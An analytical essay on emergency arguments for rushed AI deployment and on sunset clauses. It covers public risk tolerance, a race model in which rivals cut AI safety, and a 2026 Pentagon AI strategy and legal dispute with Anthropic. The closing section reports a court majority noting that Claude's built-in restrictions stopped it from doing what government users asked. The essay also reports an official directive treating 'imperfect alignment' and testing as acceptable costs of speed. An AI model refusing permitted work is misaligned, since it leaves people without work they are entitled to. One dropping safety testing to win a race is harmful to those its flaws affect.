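# Emergency arguments for rushed AI deployment, and whether sunset clauses restrain it

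## What are emergency framing and sunset clauses?

Emergency framing means presenting a decision as a response to an imminent catastrophe, so that delay itself counts as a danger. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Governments often use emergency framing to rush a new technology into use, and offer objectors a sunset clause.

Two government decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) differ in whether they set an end date. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which the Secretary told senior staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend. The memorandum sets many deadlines for going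 faster but no date for ending the wartime approach. In May 2023 the French Parliament's *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023) let police, fire and transport security services use algorithmic video surveillance at large public events, but only as an experiment ending on 31 March 2025. Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images in real time and flags predefined events, such as an abandoned bag.

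### An argument and a legal status

Framing a problem means emphasising some aspects of it in a way that favours one diagnosis and one remedy. *Risk?*, a 2021 review of the phrase "climate emergency" by McHugh, Lemos and Morrison, distinguishes the emergency frame from the older language of risk. Both involve uncertainty, but an emergency adds threat and urgency. Speaking of a climate emergency rather than climate risk shifts the question from how to manage a future loss to what to do now.

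Scholars of international relations call the strongest form of emergency framing a "securitizing move". A political actor names an existential threat to the nation or the regime and claims that its urgency justifies measures beyond normal procedure. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do), applies the idea to AI. It argues that people accept the claim more easily when they have no direct experience of the technology to weigh against the warning. That is more often the case with military AI than with chatbots.

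A declared emergency is a legal status that begins when an authorised official makes a declaration under a statute or constitution, activating powers that are otherwise unavailable. Emergency framing does not activate powers itself, but is used to persuade people to vote for new ones or to use discretion they already have. A declaration does not always grant powers. By May 2020, 1,488 jurisdictions in 30 countries had declared a climate emergency, according to McHugh and colleagues, who describe the declaration as a symbol of serious mobilisation. The Pentagon's wartime language is also framing. The monthly board that the Secretary set up to remove obstacles can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, which the department could have relaxed anyway.

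A legal emergency usually has a formal end, so a legislature can set a power to expire then, but an emergency argument has no such end. The Department of War memorandum describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", with no natural point at which to stop.

An emergency frame can be accurate, since people sometimes do die because of delay. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that talk of a "purported AI arms race" has let AI companies and safety organisations decide how much risk the public should bear, and has lowered the safety and security thresholds for military AI. People can also underrate a danger until it strikes, and a legislature that then ignores their alarm makes things worse. Sunset clauses appeal to legislators partly because they can pass one without settling whether they are overrating or underrating the danger.

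### How an expiry date works

The standard theoretical account of sunset clauses is *Temporary Legislation*, by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007). Gersen points out that the device is old. By the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on which temporary laws needed renewal, and Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years.

If the legislature does nothing, a permanent law continues and a temporary one expires. That is the only formal difference between them, but it matters because passing laws is hard. In the United States, a new law needs both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. Opponents of a permanent power must assemble a majority to repeal it, whereas a sunset clause requires its supporters to assemble one to renew it, so the power ends if Congress deadlocks. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in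 a First Congress debate over import duties, saying that without an end date, the president or a single house could block a repeal.

The less likely renewal is, the more a sunset date reduces a power's value to those who want it. Gersen writes the present value of a permanent law as v + δv + δ²v + …, which sums to v/(1 − δ), where v is the benefit in each period and δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now. If δ = 0.9 and each period is a year, a permanent power is worth 10v, and a three-year power with no prospect of renewal is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v = 2.71v.

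That simple case leaves out renewal. If legislators renew the law for another three years with probability r each time it is due to expire, the power is worth 2.71v/(1 − 0.729r). That is about 4.3v when r is 0.5, 7.9v when r is 0.9, and the full 10v when renewal is certain. An agency or supplier that expects automatic renewal can plan as if the law were permanent.

An end date also affects the initial vote on a law. Gersen notes, on anecdotal evidence, that opponents find it harder to block a temporary law than an equivalent permanent one. The date can also be part of a law's legal basis. The French constitution permits experimental laws if their purpose and duration are limited. In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the camera law against opposition deputies who thought the experiment too long, and noted that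 Parliament had fixed its maximum length precisely.

### What the date is for

One purpose of a sunset clause is to force a fresh vote. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for this when he defended the US Constitution's rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents", and each vote would give the opposition an occasion to raise the alarm. Gersen is only partly persuaded, because a later Congress might well repeal a policy that is plainly against the public interest without any deadline. And if legislators pass temporary laws easily because they are temporary, and then debate the renewals less, a series of short laws could keep a bad policy in force longer than one permanent law would.

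A sunset clause should also give legislators more evidence to decide on. Gersen argues that when a question has a right answer that nobody yet knows, deciding in stages is better than deciding once, because legislators know at least as much at the second vote as at the first. Deciding in stages also discourages exaggeration by lobbyists, who often know more than the legislators they brief, because a company that overstates what its product can do must later return to the same committee.

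The French camera law is a serious attempt at this. Parliament required the government to deliver an evaluation by 31 December 2024, three months before the power ended, and gave opposition members of both chambers a role in it. The Conseil constitutionnel added that if Parliament wanted to make the system permanent, it would have to act on the evaluation's findings, weighing the system's effectiveness against its intrusion on privacy, and that the court could then review the law again. The resulting report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), is dated January 2025, which left less than three months to act on it.

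Lawmakers may not use the evidence that a temporary law produces. Gersen gives the example of a US tax credit for employers who hired from targeted groups. Studies found that it had little or no influence on hiring, but Congress still extended it and made it permanent. The evidence can also be misleading, because people may rush to exploit a benefit before it ends or decline to make costly changes for a rule that may expire. Gersen concludes that temporary laws work best as a source of information when the knowledge comes from elsewhere, such as scientific research, and the law only provides time for it to develop. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, goes further and denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

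The purpose of sunset clauses most relevant to emergency framing is to limit the damage of a hasty decision. People tend to overestimate dangers that are new, vivid or recent, and politicians respond to the pressure. Roger Noll and James Krier, whose proposal Gersen discusses, wanted slow procedures to hold politicians back until the panic passed. Gersen thinks legislators will often act anyway, and may be right to, so it is better to let them act but only temporarily. An end date gives an overreaction time to fade before the legislature settles the long-term policy, though it doesn't correct anyone's beliefs.

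That argument assumes that the alarm will subside before the expiry date. A race with no end point can cause new alarm at every renewal. An expiry date also does not undo what officials did while the power was in force, such as gathering data or buying systems.

### Sunsets on restrictions, and reviews without a sunset

The sunset clauses discussed so far end a power, so officials lose it if the legislature doesn't act. A sunset on a restriction has the opposite effect. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and they became legal again in 2004 because it didn't renew the ban. Similarly, if a ban on police face recognition had an end date and legislators deadlocked over renewing it, police could use the technology again. Whether an expiry date restrains a technology therefore depends on whether it ends a power or a restriction.

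A review clause requires someone to examine a law or report on it by a certain date, but the law stays in force regardless of the findings. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission must review its telecommunications rules every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made them unnecessary, but a rule does not expire if the review is late. The French Olympics law contains both a sunset clause and a review clause. Parliament set an end date for the camera experiment and required an evaluation of it. In another article of the law, Parliament allowed the national anti-doping laboratory to run certain genetic tests on athletes, with a report due by 1 June 2025 but no end date.

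The two devices can also achieve little when combined. After 1976 about half the American states adopted some form of "sunset legislation", under which state agencies would close unless they survived a periodic review. The reviews were expensive and legislators soon lost interest. Gersen cites Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, who observed that the states using sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which would probably have gone anyway.

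### What can happen when the date arrives

*Renewal* extends a temporary power for another fixed period. It can require only a very small change to a law's text. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*, which the French government proposed for a transport security bill, consisted of two new dates, 31 December 2027 for the end of the camera experiment and 30 September 2027 for the evaluation deadline.

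*Renewal on narrower terms* continues the power with new limits. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a legal blog post, gives the example of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress added privacy protections when it renewed the law in 2006. The blogger sees this as part of a wider pattern in which emergency laws create a fear of overreach and later laws soften the provisions that caused it.

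*Conversion* means making a temporary power permanent. In 1988, Congress did this to a stopgap law that required bankrupt companies to keep paying their retirees' medical benefits.

A power *lapses* when its end date passes without renewal. Congress renewed the law on independent counsels, outside prosecutors who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it lapse. A savings clause can soften a lapse by allowing existing investigations, orders or certifications to continue. The first federal bankruptcy statute, of 1800, had a savings clause that would have let officials complete open proceedings after the statute expired. A temporary law can also end early, as this one did when Congress repealed it after three of its five years.

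*Lapse in law while the practice continues* needs its own category because equipment and habits can outlast the legal permission for them. The agency may find another legal basis or carry on without one. The French camera law requires the images used to train the software to be destroyed once the experiment ends, but has no matching rule for the software itself. Persistence can even be the aim of a temporary law. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose temporary law as a "nudge" towards better choices. Path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones, can affect a police force that has reorganised its control room around a new tool as well as a citizen who has changed a habit.

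*Restoration* means bringing back a lapsed power through a later law. For centuries, English parliaments revived expired statutes in the same acts that continued others about to expire.

How often Congress renews temporary laws or lets them expire is harder to establish. In 2007, Gersen had no comprehensive count, only enough cases to show that Congress does some of each.

### When a sunset clause counts as a constraint

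A sunset clause constrains a deployment if the expiry date causes officials to do less with the system than they would under a permanent law.

A sunset clause counts as restraining a deployment only if it visibly reduces operations, meaning that officials switch the system off, use it in fewer places or for fewer purposes, or delete data they would have kept. A lapse followed by a shutdown qualifies, as does renewal on narrower terms if they change what operators do and not only what they write down. Renewal without changes and conversion do not qualify, even after a long and well-informed debate, because the clause forced a new vote but left the deployment as it was. A legal lapse does not qualify either if the practice continues. If the authority lapses and is later restored, only the gap counts, and only if use stopped during it.

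It is harder to show that a system ended because of the sunset date, since systems can also end because the threat passed, the software did not work, the money ran out or a court intervened. Better evidence would be a limit that legislators won in return for voting to renew, or an agency's decision not to buy equipment because its authority might expire. The agency's decision can come long before the sunset date, so a search confined to the final vote would miss it.

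The test also compares a temporary power with a permanent one, which makes sense only if legislators would have passed either. Sometimes the promise of expiry wins the deciding votes. The right comparison is then with no power at all, and if legislators later renew the power, the sunset clause has helped the deployment spread.

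## How does the prospect of catastrophe change the risks people accept?

Legislators who pass a hurried law with an end date have already decided that waiting is more dangerous than acting. Whether they are right depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the new power or technology would do to prevent it. People making an emergency case tend to talk mainly about the likelihood.

### When testing first is worth the delay

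Suppose an agency can deploy a new system now or test it for several months first. Testing is the better choice when

q·D > h·T·r·C

The left side is the expected benefit of testing, which is the chance q that it catches a serious flaw times the harm D that the agency then avoids. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, where h is the chance of the catastrophe in any one month, T is the number of months of delay, C is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and r is the share of that loss that the technology would prevent.

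Suppose q is 0.1, D is 20, T is 6 and C is 100, with D and C in the same units. Testing is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the choice depends on h and r.

| Monthly chance of catastrophe (h) | Share of loss prevented (r) | Benefit of testing | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | Test |
| 5% | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | Deploy |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2 | 1.5 | Test |

Multiplying h by T slightly overstates the chance of a catastrophe. At 5% a month, the chance over six months is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, rather than 30%. This correction doesn't change the choices in the table.

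With r at 0.2, the agency should deploy rather than test once h passes about 1.7% a month. But even at 5% a month, it should test first if r is below about 0.067. A shorter test can also be worth running if it would catch the same flaws. At h = 5% and r = 0.2, the loss from a delay of less than two months is below 2, which is small enough to justify the test.

People who argue from emergency mostly argue for h, saying that an attack is coming, a virus is spreading or a rival is close behind. They may have good evidence for h without having shown anything about r. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race with China by saying that the United States should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark as typical of how officials and AI companies use national security to argue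 against rules, a bargain it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Cruz's argument works only if lighter rules would put the United States ahead and being ahead would avert the harm. Both are claims about r, and someone could doubt them while accepting everything Cruz believes about China.

Warnings of human extinction raise C instead, so even a tiny chance of that loss makes the expected loss enormous. But if the flaw that testing might catch could cause a disaster on the same scale, D is as large as C. The two then cancel, and testing is worthwhile whenever q > h·T·r. With h at 5%, a six-month delay and r at 0.2, more than a 6% chance of catching such a flaw justifies the wait.

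### Fear, anger and the odds

Few people make this calculation, and strong emotion affects how they estimate its parts. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, whose participants offered to pay only slightly more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than a 1% chance of one. When the threat was a loss of cash, offers rose steeply with the probability.

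People can also consider the odds and get them badly wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Even the lower figure would mean attacks directly affecting about one American in five within a year. The error seems to have been specific to the danger in the news. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) found in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* that judgements of terror risks depended on whether respondents were within 100 miles of the attack site, while judgements of routine risks, such as other violent crime, did not.

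*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. The study used a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. In pilot tests, the researchers had looked for video clips of news coverage of the terrorist attacks that reliably provoked one emotion or the other, according to their account reproduced in *Security Perception* (2008). The same pattern appeared in people's unprompted reactions.

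*Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reported that angry respondents thought further attacks less likely than frightened respondents did, yet supported tougher policies. So public support for a drastic measure is poor evidence that the public thinks the danger is high. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments, with 2,395 participants in total, in which anger was the main cause of the change in attitudes after terrorism, and the change was fairly narrow. If that holds generally, an attack would increase support for measures against the attackers more easily than for rushed technology of every kind.

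### Trading rights for safety

The best evidence on what people will give up comes from the months after September 11 and from the COVID-19 pandemic.

Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Davis and Silver (2004, *Civil Liberties vs. Security*) asked roughly 1,450 Americans to choose between a freedom and a security measure on a range of issues. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. Those who were very concerned about another attack chose the freedom 53% of the time on average, compared with 69% for those who were not very concerned.

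Trust in government mattered about as much. People who distrusted the government were less willing to trade away liberties however threatened they felt, so an emergency appeal works best for a government that people already trust. After adjustment for other differences between respondents, those who felt unthreatened and never trusted the government took the pro-liberty side 67–72% of the time, compared with 46–50% for those who felt threatened and always trusted it.

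Even then, people did not accept every restriction. In the same survey, 72% were prepared to treat someone as guilty by association with a terrorist organisation, but only 35% would accept more wiretapping and 10% would restrict non-violent protest. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported early results in which 84% of Americans were concerned about another attack, but a majority still refused to give up civil liberties for more security.

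*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two reactions that are both called "fear": perceived threat, which is the belief that another attack is likely, and anxiety, which is feeling scared or worried. The researchers interviewed 1,549 adults between October 2001 and March 2002 and found that the two were related but distinct (correlation 0.57). Most people perceived a threat, but only a minority were very anxious.

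Perceived threat raised support for almost every measure in the survey. Moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile of perceived threat raised the probability of supporting a national identity card by 24 percentage points, military action by 21, and government monitoring of ordinary people's phone calls and emails by 16. In the questions on civil liberties, no other variable, including party and ideology, had a larger effect. Anxiety lowered support for military action by 14 points and had no significant effect on support for surveillance.

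Anxious respondents also knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden, although they watched slightly more television news. Huddy and colleagues attribute this to worry taking up the mental capacity needed to absorb new information. If so, frightened people are in a poor position to judge whether a proposed measure would work.

These are correlations, and people who already favour tough policies might also be quicker to see threats. The pandemic let researchers get around this problem. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. It models each person as giving up a freedom when the health risk they perceive rises above their threshold for that freedom. At the start of the pandemic, 77% of respondents said they would sacrifice some of their rights, with country shares ranging from 42% in Japan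 to 83% in China.

To test whether worry about health caused this willingness, they first used local surges in COVID-19 deaths, which made people more worried for reasons unrelated to their politics. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry made people 10.5 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights, 12.9 points more willing to relax privacy protections and 17.4 points more willing to accept government control of the media. They also ran an experiment within a survey of 13,352 people in seven countries, telling half the participants outside China how quickly the disease could spread and overwhelm hospitals. In the experiment, the same increase in worry made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice rights and 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app.

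One question in that survey comes close to measuring r. Participants stated how many lives each policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die, before they would support it. Without the added information, they required 55 for the government to track everyone's phone and 49 for it to track the phones of people who had tested positive. The information lowered those figures by about 14 and 11. This is what the break-even formula predicts, since a more likely catastrophe justifies a less effective remedy. It also means that people can reason about effectiveness when asked.

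A weakness of the experiment, though, is that participants learned how bad the pandemic could get but also saw graphics of how social distancing would slow it. Some may have become more willing to give up rights because they were more afraid, and others because they now believed the measures would work. US survey research on counterterrorism suggests that this belief matters, because feeling more threatened goes with more support for a policy only among people who think the policy is effective.

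Governments aren't the only influence on what people fear. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues report a further experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Some participants read about how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those participants became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently.

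### When people fear the technology

Fear makes people more cautious about a technology when the technology itself is the danger, or when using it could expose them to harm. Anxious Americans opposed military action, which might provoke another attack, but anxiety did not change their support for surveillance, which Huddy and colleagues say most Americans expected to target other people. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, which covers public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, concludes instead that anxiety increases trust in government and support for protective policies, some of them potentially anti-democratic. In both accounts, people who are afraid look for protection, and their response to a new tool depends on whether they see it as protecting or threatening them.

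Many people see AI itself as the threat. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that those who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judged packages of rules with randomly varied features so that researchers could isolate each feature's effect. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, whatever AI was being used for.

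Warnings about extinction seem to add to people's other worries about AI. In survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, headlines describing AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments don't show whether people would want AI companies to slow down or want their own country to build the technology first. The same warning can support either conclusion, depending on whether the speaker presents the danger as AI itself or as a rival who has it.

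The clearest evidence on how rivals change the risks people accept comes from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran a survey experiment on these weapons in 2016. Without any prompting, 48% of respondents opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that support rose when the question presented the weapons as more necessary, for example to protect US troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz saying that moral qualms disappear when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

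Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found a majority of Americans against such weapons, argued in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that the experiment was biased. Every prompt favoured the weapons, she objected, and none mentioned civilian deaths or machines going out of control. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that a survey with no context is unrealistic because most people form their views from what political leaders tell them. Carpenter's objection is a good one if the aim is to find out what people think without prompting. It matters less for emergency framing, because an official who wants a weapon approved will also mention the troops and leave out the malfunctions. The experiment used a convenience sample rather than a representative one, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than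 the percentages.

*AI on the Battlefield?* repeated the test with 2,500 US respondents after people had become more familiar with AI. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that other countries were already developing them, whether those countries were rivals or allies. An ally's weapons pose little threat, so part of the effect may come from a sense that everyone is developing them. Learning about foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit the weapons.

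The identity of the enemy may matter less than one would expect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the weapons would be used against a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, so opinion depends partly on a risk that emergency speeches leave out.

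### Why rivals cut safety when none of them wants to

Even a calm, well-informed government may cut corners on safety because it expects its rivals to. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the standard model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its position in the race is its capability minus s.

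A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It will overtake if

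s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to e·s > Δ.

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e if it wants to stay in front. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, its maximum safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the maximum falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the teams are level, Δ is zero, so safety is also zero at any level of enmity above zero. Disaster is then certain and both teams score nothing, although if both had taken full precautions, each would have had an even chance of winning safely. Neither team can fix this alone, because a team that adds precautions by itself loses the race to a less careful rival.

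Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding more teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can giving teams better information about each other's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has to cut precautions it would have some reason to keep if it didn't know how far behind its rivals were.

Emergency framing can make the race worse in this model. A politician who describes a rival's success as a national catastrophe raises e, and one who says the rival is only months behind lowers Δ. Either claim reduces safety if the teams believe it, even if it is exaggerated. The race also affects r. If one country drops its testing to get ahead and the other does the same, the gap between them stays the same, and neither has prevented any of the loss it feared.

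The model is simple. Real developers can change their precautions as they go, inspect each other or make agreements, and some safety work makes a system more useful rather than slower. People also disagree about how real the US–China race is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an essay by Garrison Lovely titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". If Lovely is right, a government that cuts safety because it thinks it is in a race may create that race.

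### Can looser limits be rational?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the main case for loosening limits in an emergency. They argue that governments must trade security off against liberty, and that security becomes more valuable as a threat grows, so the right balance shifts toward it. On their view, even a calm government would then be wrong to keep its peacetime limits. The break-even formula works the same way. With r at 0.2, an agency that tests when h is 1% and deploys when h is 5% is being consistent.

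Posner and Vermeule also doubt that fear makes official decisions worse overall. Fear can make people take a real danger seriously after years of complacency. Posner and Vermeule want courts to defer to the government during an emergency because judges get frightened too, know less about the threat than the executive does, and act more slowly.

Sunstein's probability neglect is a problem for this view because elected governments respond to the public. If voters react to how horrifying an event was and pay little attention to how likely it is to happen again, officials who give them what they want will loosen limits too far. The disagreement is largely about whether officials' estimates of h follow the evidence or the public mood. Posner and Vermeule have good grounds for saying that the executive usually knows more about the threat than a court does. Their argument for deference is weaker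 for r, because outsiders can test whether a face recognition system identifies the right people or a triage tool picks out the sickest patients, and an agency that has already bought the system has reasons not to examine it too closely.

### How quickly the shift fades

If people accept looser limits because the danger has grown, they should want tighter ones when it shrinks. This is roughly what happened during the pandemic. Alsan and colleagues found that people's willingness to sacrifice rights dropped by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and the middle of June 2020, as cases and worry about health both fell. The link between worry and willingness stayed fairly constant over the following months, so opinion seems to have followed the perceived danger down as well as up. That supports Posner and Vermeule, at least where the public is concerned.

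After September 11, opinion was slower to recover. Huddy and colleagues found that perceived threat and anxiety fell during the last months of 2001 and then levelled off, but support for national security policies did not change before their survey ended in March 2002. They suggest the Bush administration's repeated terrorist alerts may have kept the sense of threat high. A government that wants to keep an emergency power can help sustain the alarm that justifies it, which is harder with a virus when anyone can look up the number of deaths.

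*The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs* reports a panel survey that Davis and Silver ran in three waves between the winter of 2001–02 and 2004. Support for civil liberties grew considerably on some issues. The share who opposed detaining non-citizens indefinitely without charge rose from 51% in the first wave to 57% in 2003 and 61% in 2004, and the share who would let teachers criticise US policy on terrorism rose from 38% to 50% to 53%. On other issues, support grew little or not at all. Opposition to wiretapping was 65% at the start and 67% at the end, while opposition to a national identity card slipped from 46% to 42%. Only 349 of the roughly 1,450 original participants remained in 2004, so small differences mean little.

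Between 2003 and 2004, people who lost trust in the government were more likely to return to defending civil liberties. Changes in a person's sense of threat did not predict changes in their views, so feeling safer was not the main reason for the return. Fear can also outlast a short sunset clause. In the second half of 2004, almost three years after the attacks, 80% of the remaining panel were still concerned about another attack.

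## How have governments used urgency to speed up or restrain AI?

In June 2026 the US government used urgency first to speed up AI and then to restrain it. On 5 June President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Seven days later his Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading US AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models.

The fullest official case for hurrying is the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued on 9 January.

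### What Hegseth ordered in January

The Department of War memorandum is best known for the claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In terms of the break-even formula, Hegseth was declaring that delay does more harm than testing does good, for every system at once and without an estimate of either. Yet the systems differ a great deal. Among the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" he launched, GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial chatbots, and many of the chatbots' mistakes will do little harm. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and a flaw there could kill the wrong people. An agency could sensibly skip a six-month test for GenAI.mil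 and insist on one for Agent Network.

Hegseth also wanted a delivery schedule that would let the military deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing vendors. That limits T, the length of the delay, and rules out a two-month test, however serious the flaws it might catch.

The passage on "blockers" is harder to interpret. Hegseth told staff to eliminate blockers to data sharing, to authorizations to operate (the security approvals that systems need before they can run on military networks), and to "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this could mean removing whatever delays testing, which would be good for safety. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the tests themselves may count as blockers. His speech announcing the policy did not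 resolve the ambiguity. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" and said the department was "blowing up" all of them.

The monthly Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so the remaining protection depends on how much Congress has put into law. The department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy, so the board can waive it. Hegseth also made it harder for officials to refuse data to the department's AI office by requiring them to justify any refusal to an under secretary within seven days.

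Another clause gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. AI companies normally attach a usage policy to their models, which lists things customers may not do. Under the new terms, the military would accept only the limits set by law. Where the law is old or doesn't address a particular use, a usage policy may be the only limit.

None of these instructions expires, so an official who wants the old procedures back has to win a change of policy.

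### The dispute with Anthropic

The department had been pressing Anthropic to accept such terms since the autumn of 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the department asked the company to drop every restriction, it dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

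Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid uses of Claude than about what the military should do with it.

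On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. That second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

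At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The exclusion was permanent, although the military could keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. Six months is a long time to keep using software from a company that supposedly posed a sabotage risk, but removing it overnight would also have been risky.

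Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. The government's risk analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no means of doing so, because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

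For the same reason, Lin saw no emergency that would excuse the government from hearing Anthropic before acting. Such an emergency might arise if a terrorist group could move its money before officials froze it. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the parallel exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's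 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In the majority's view, the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

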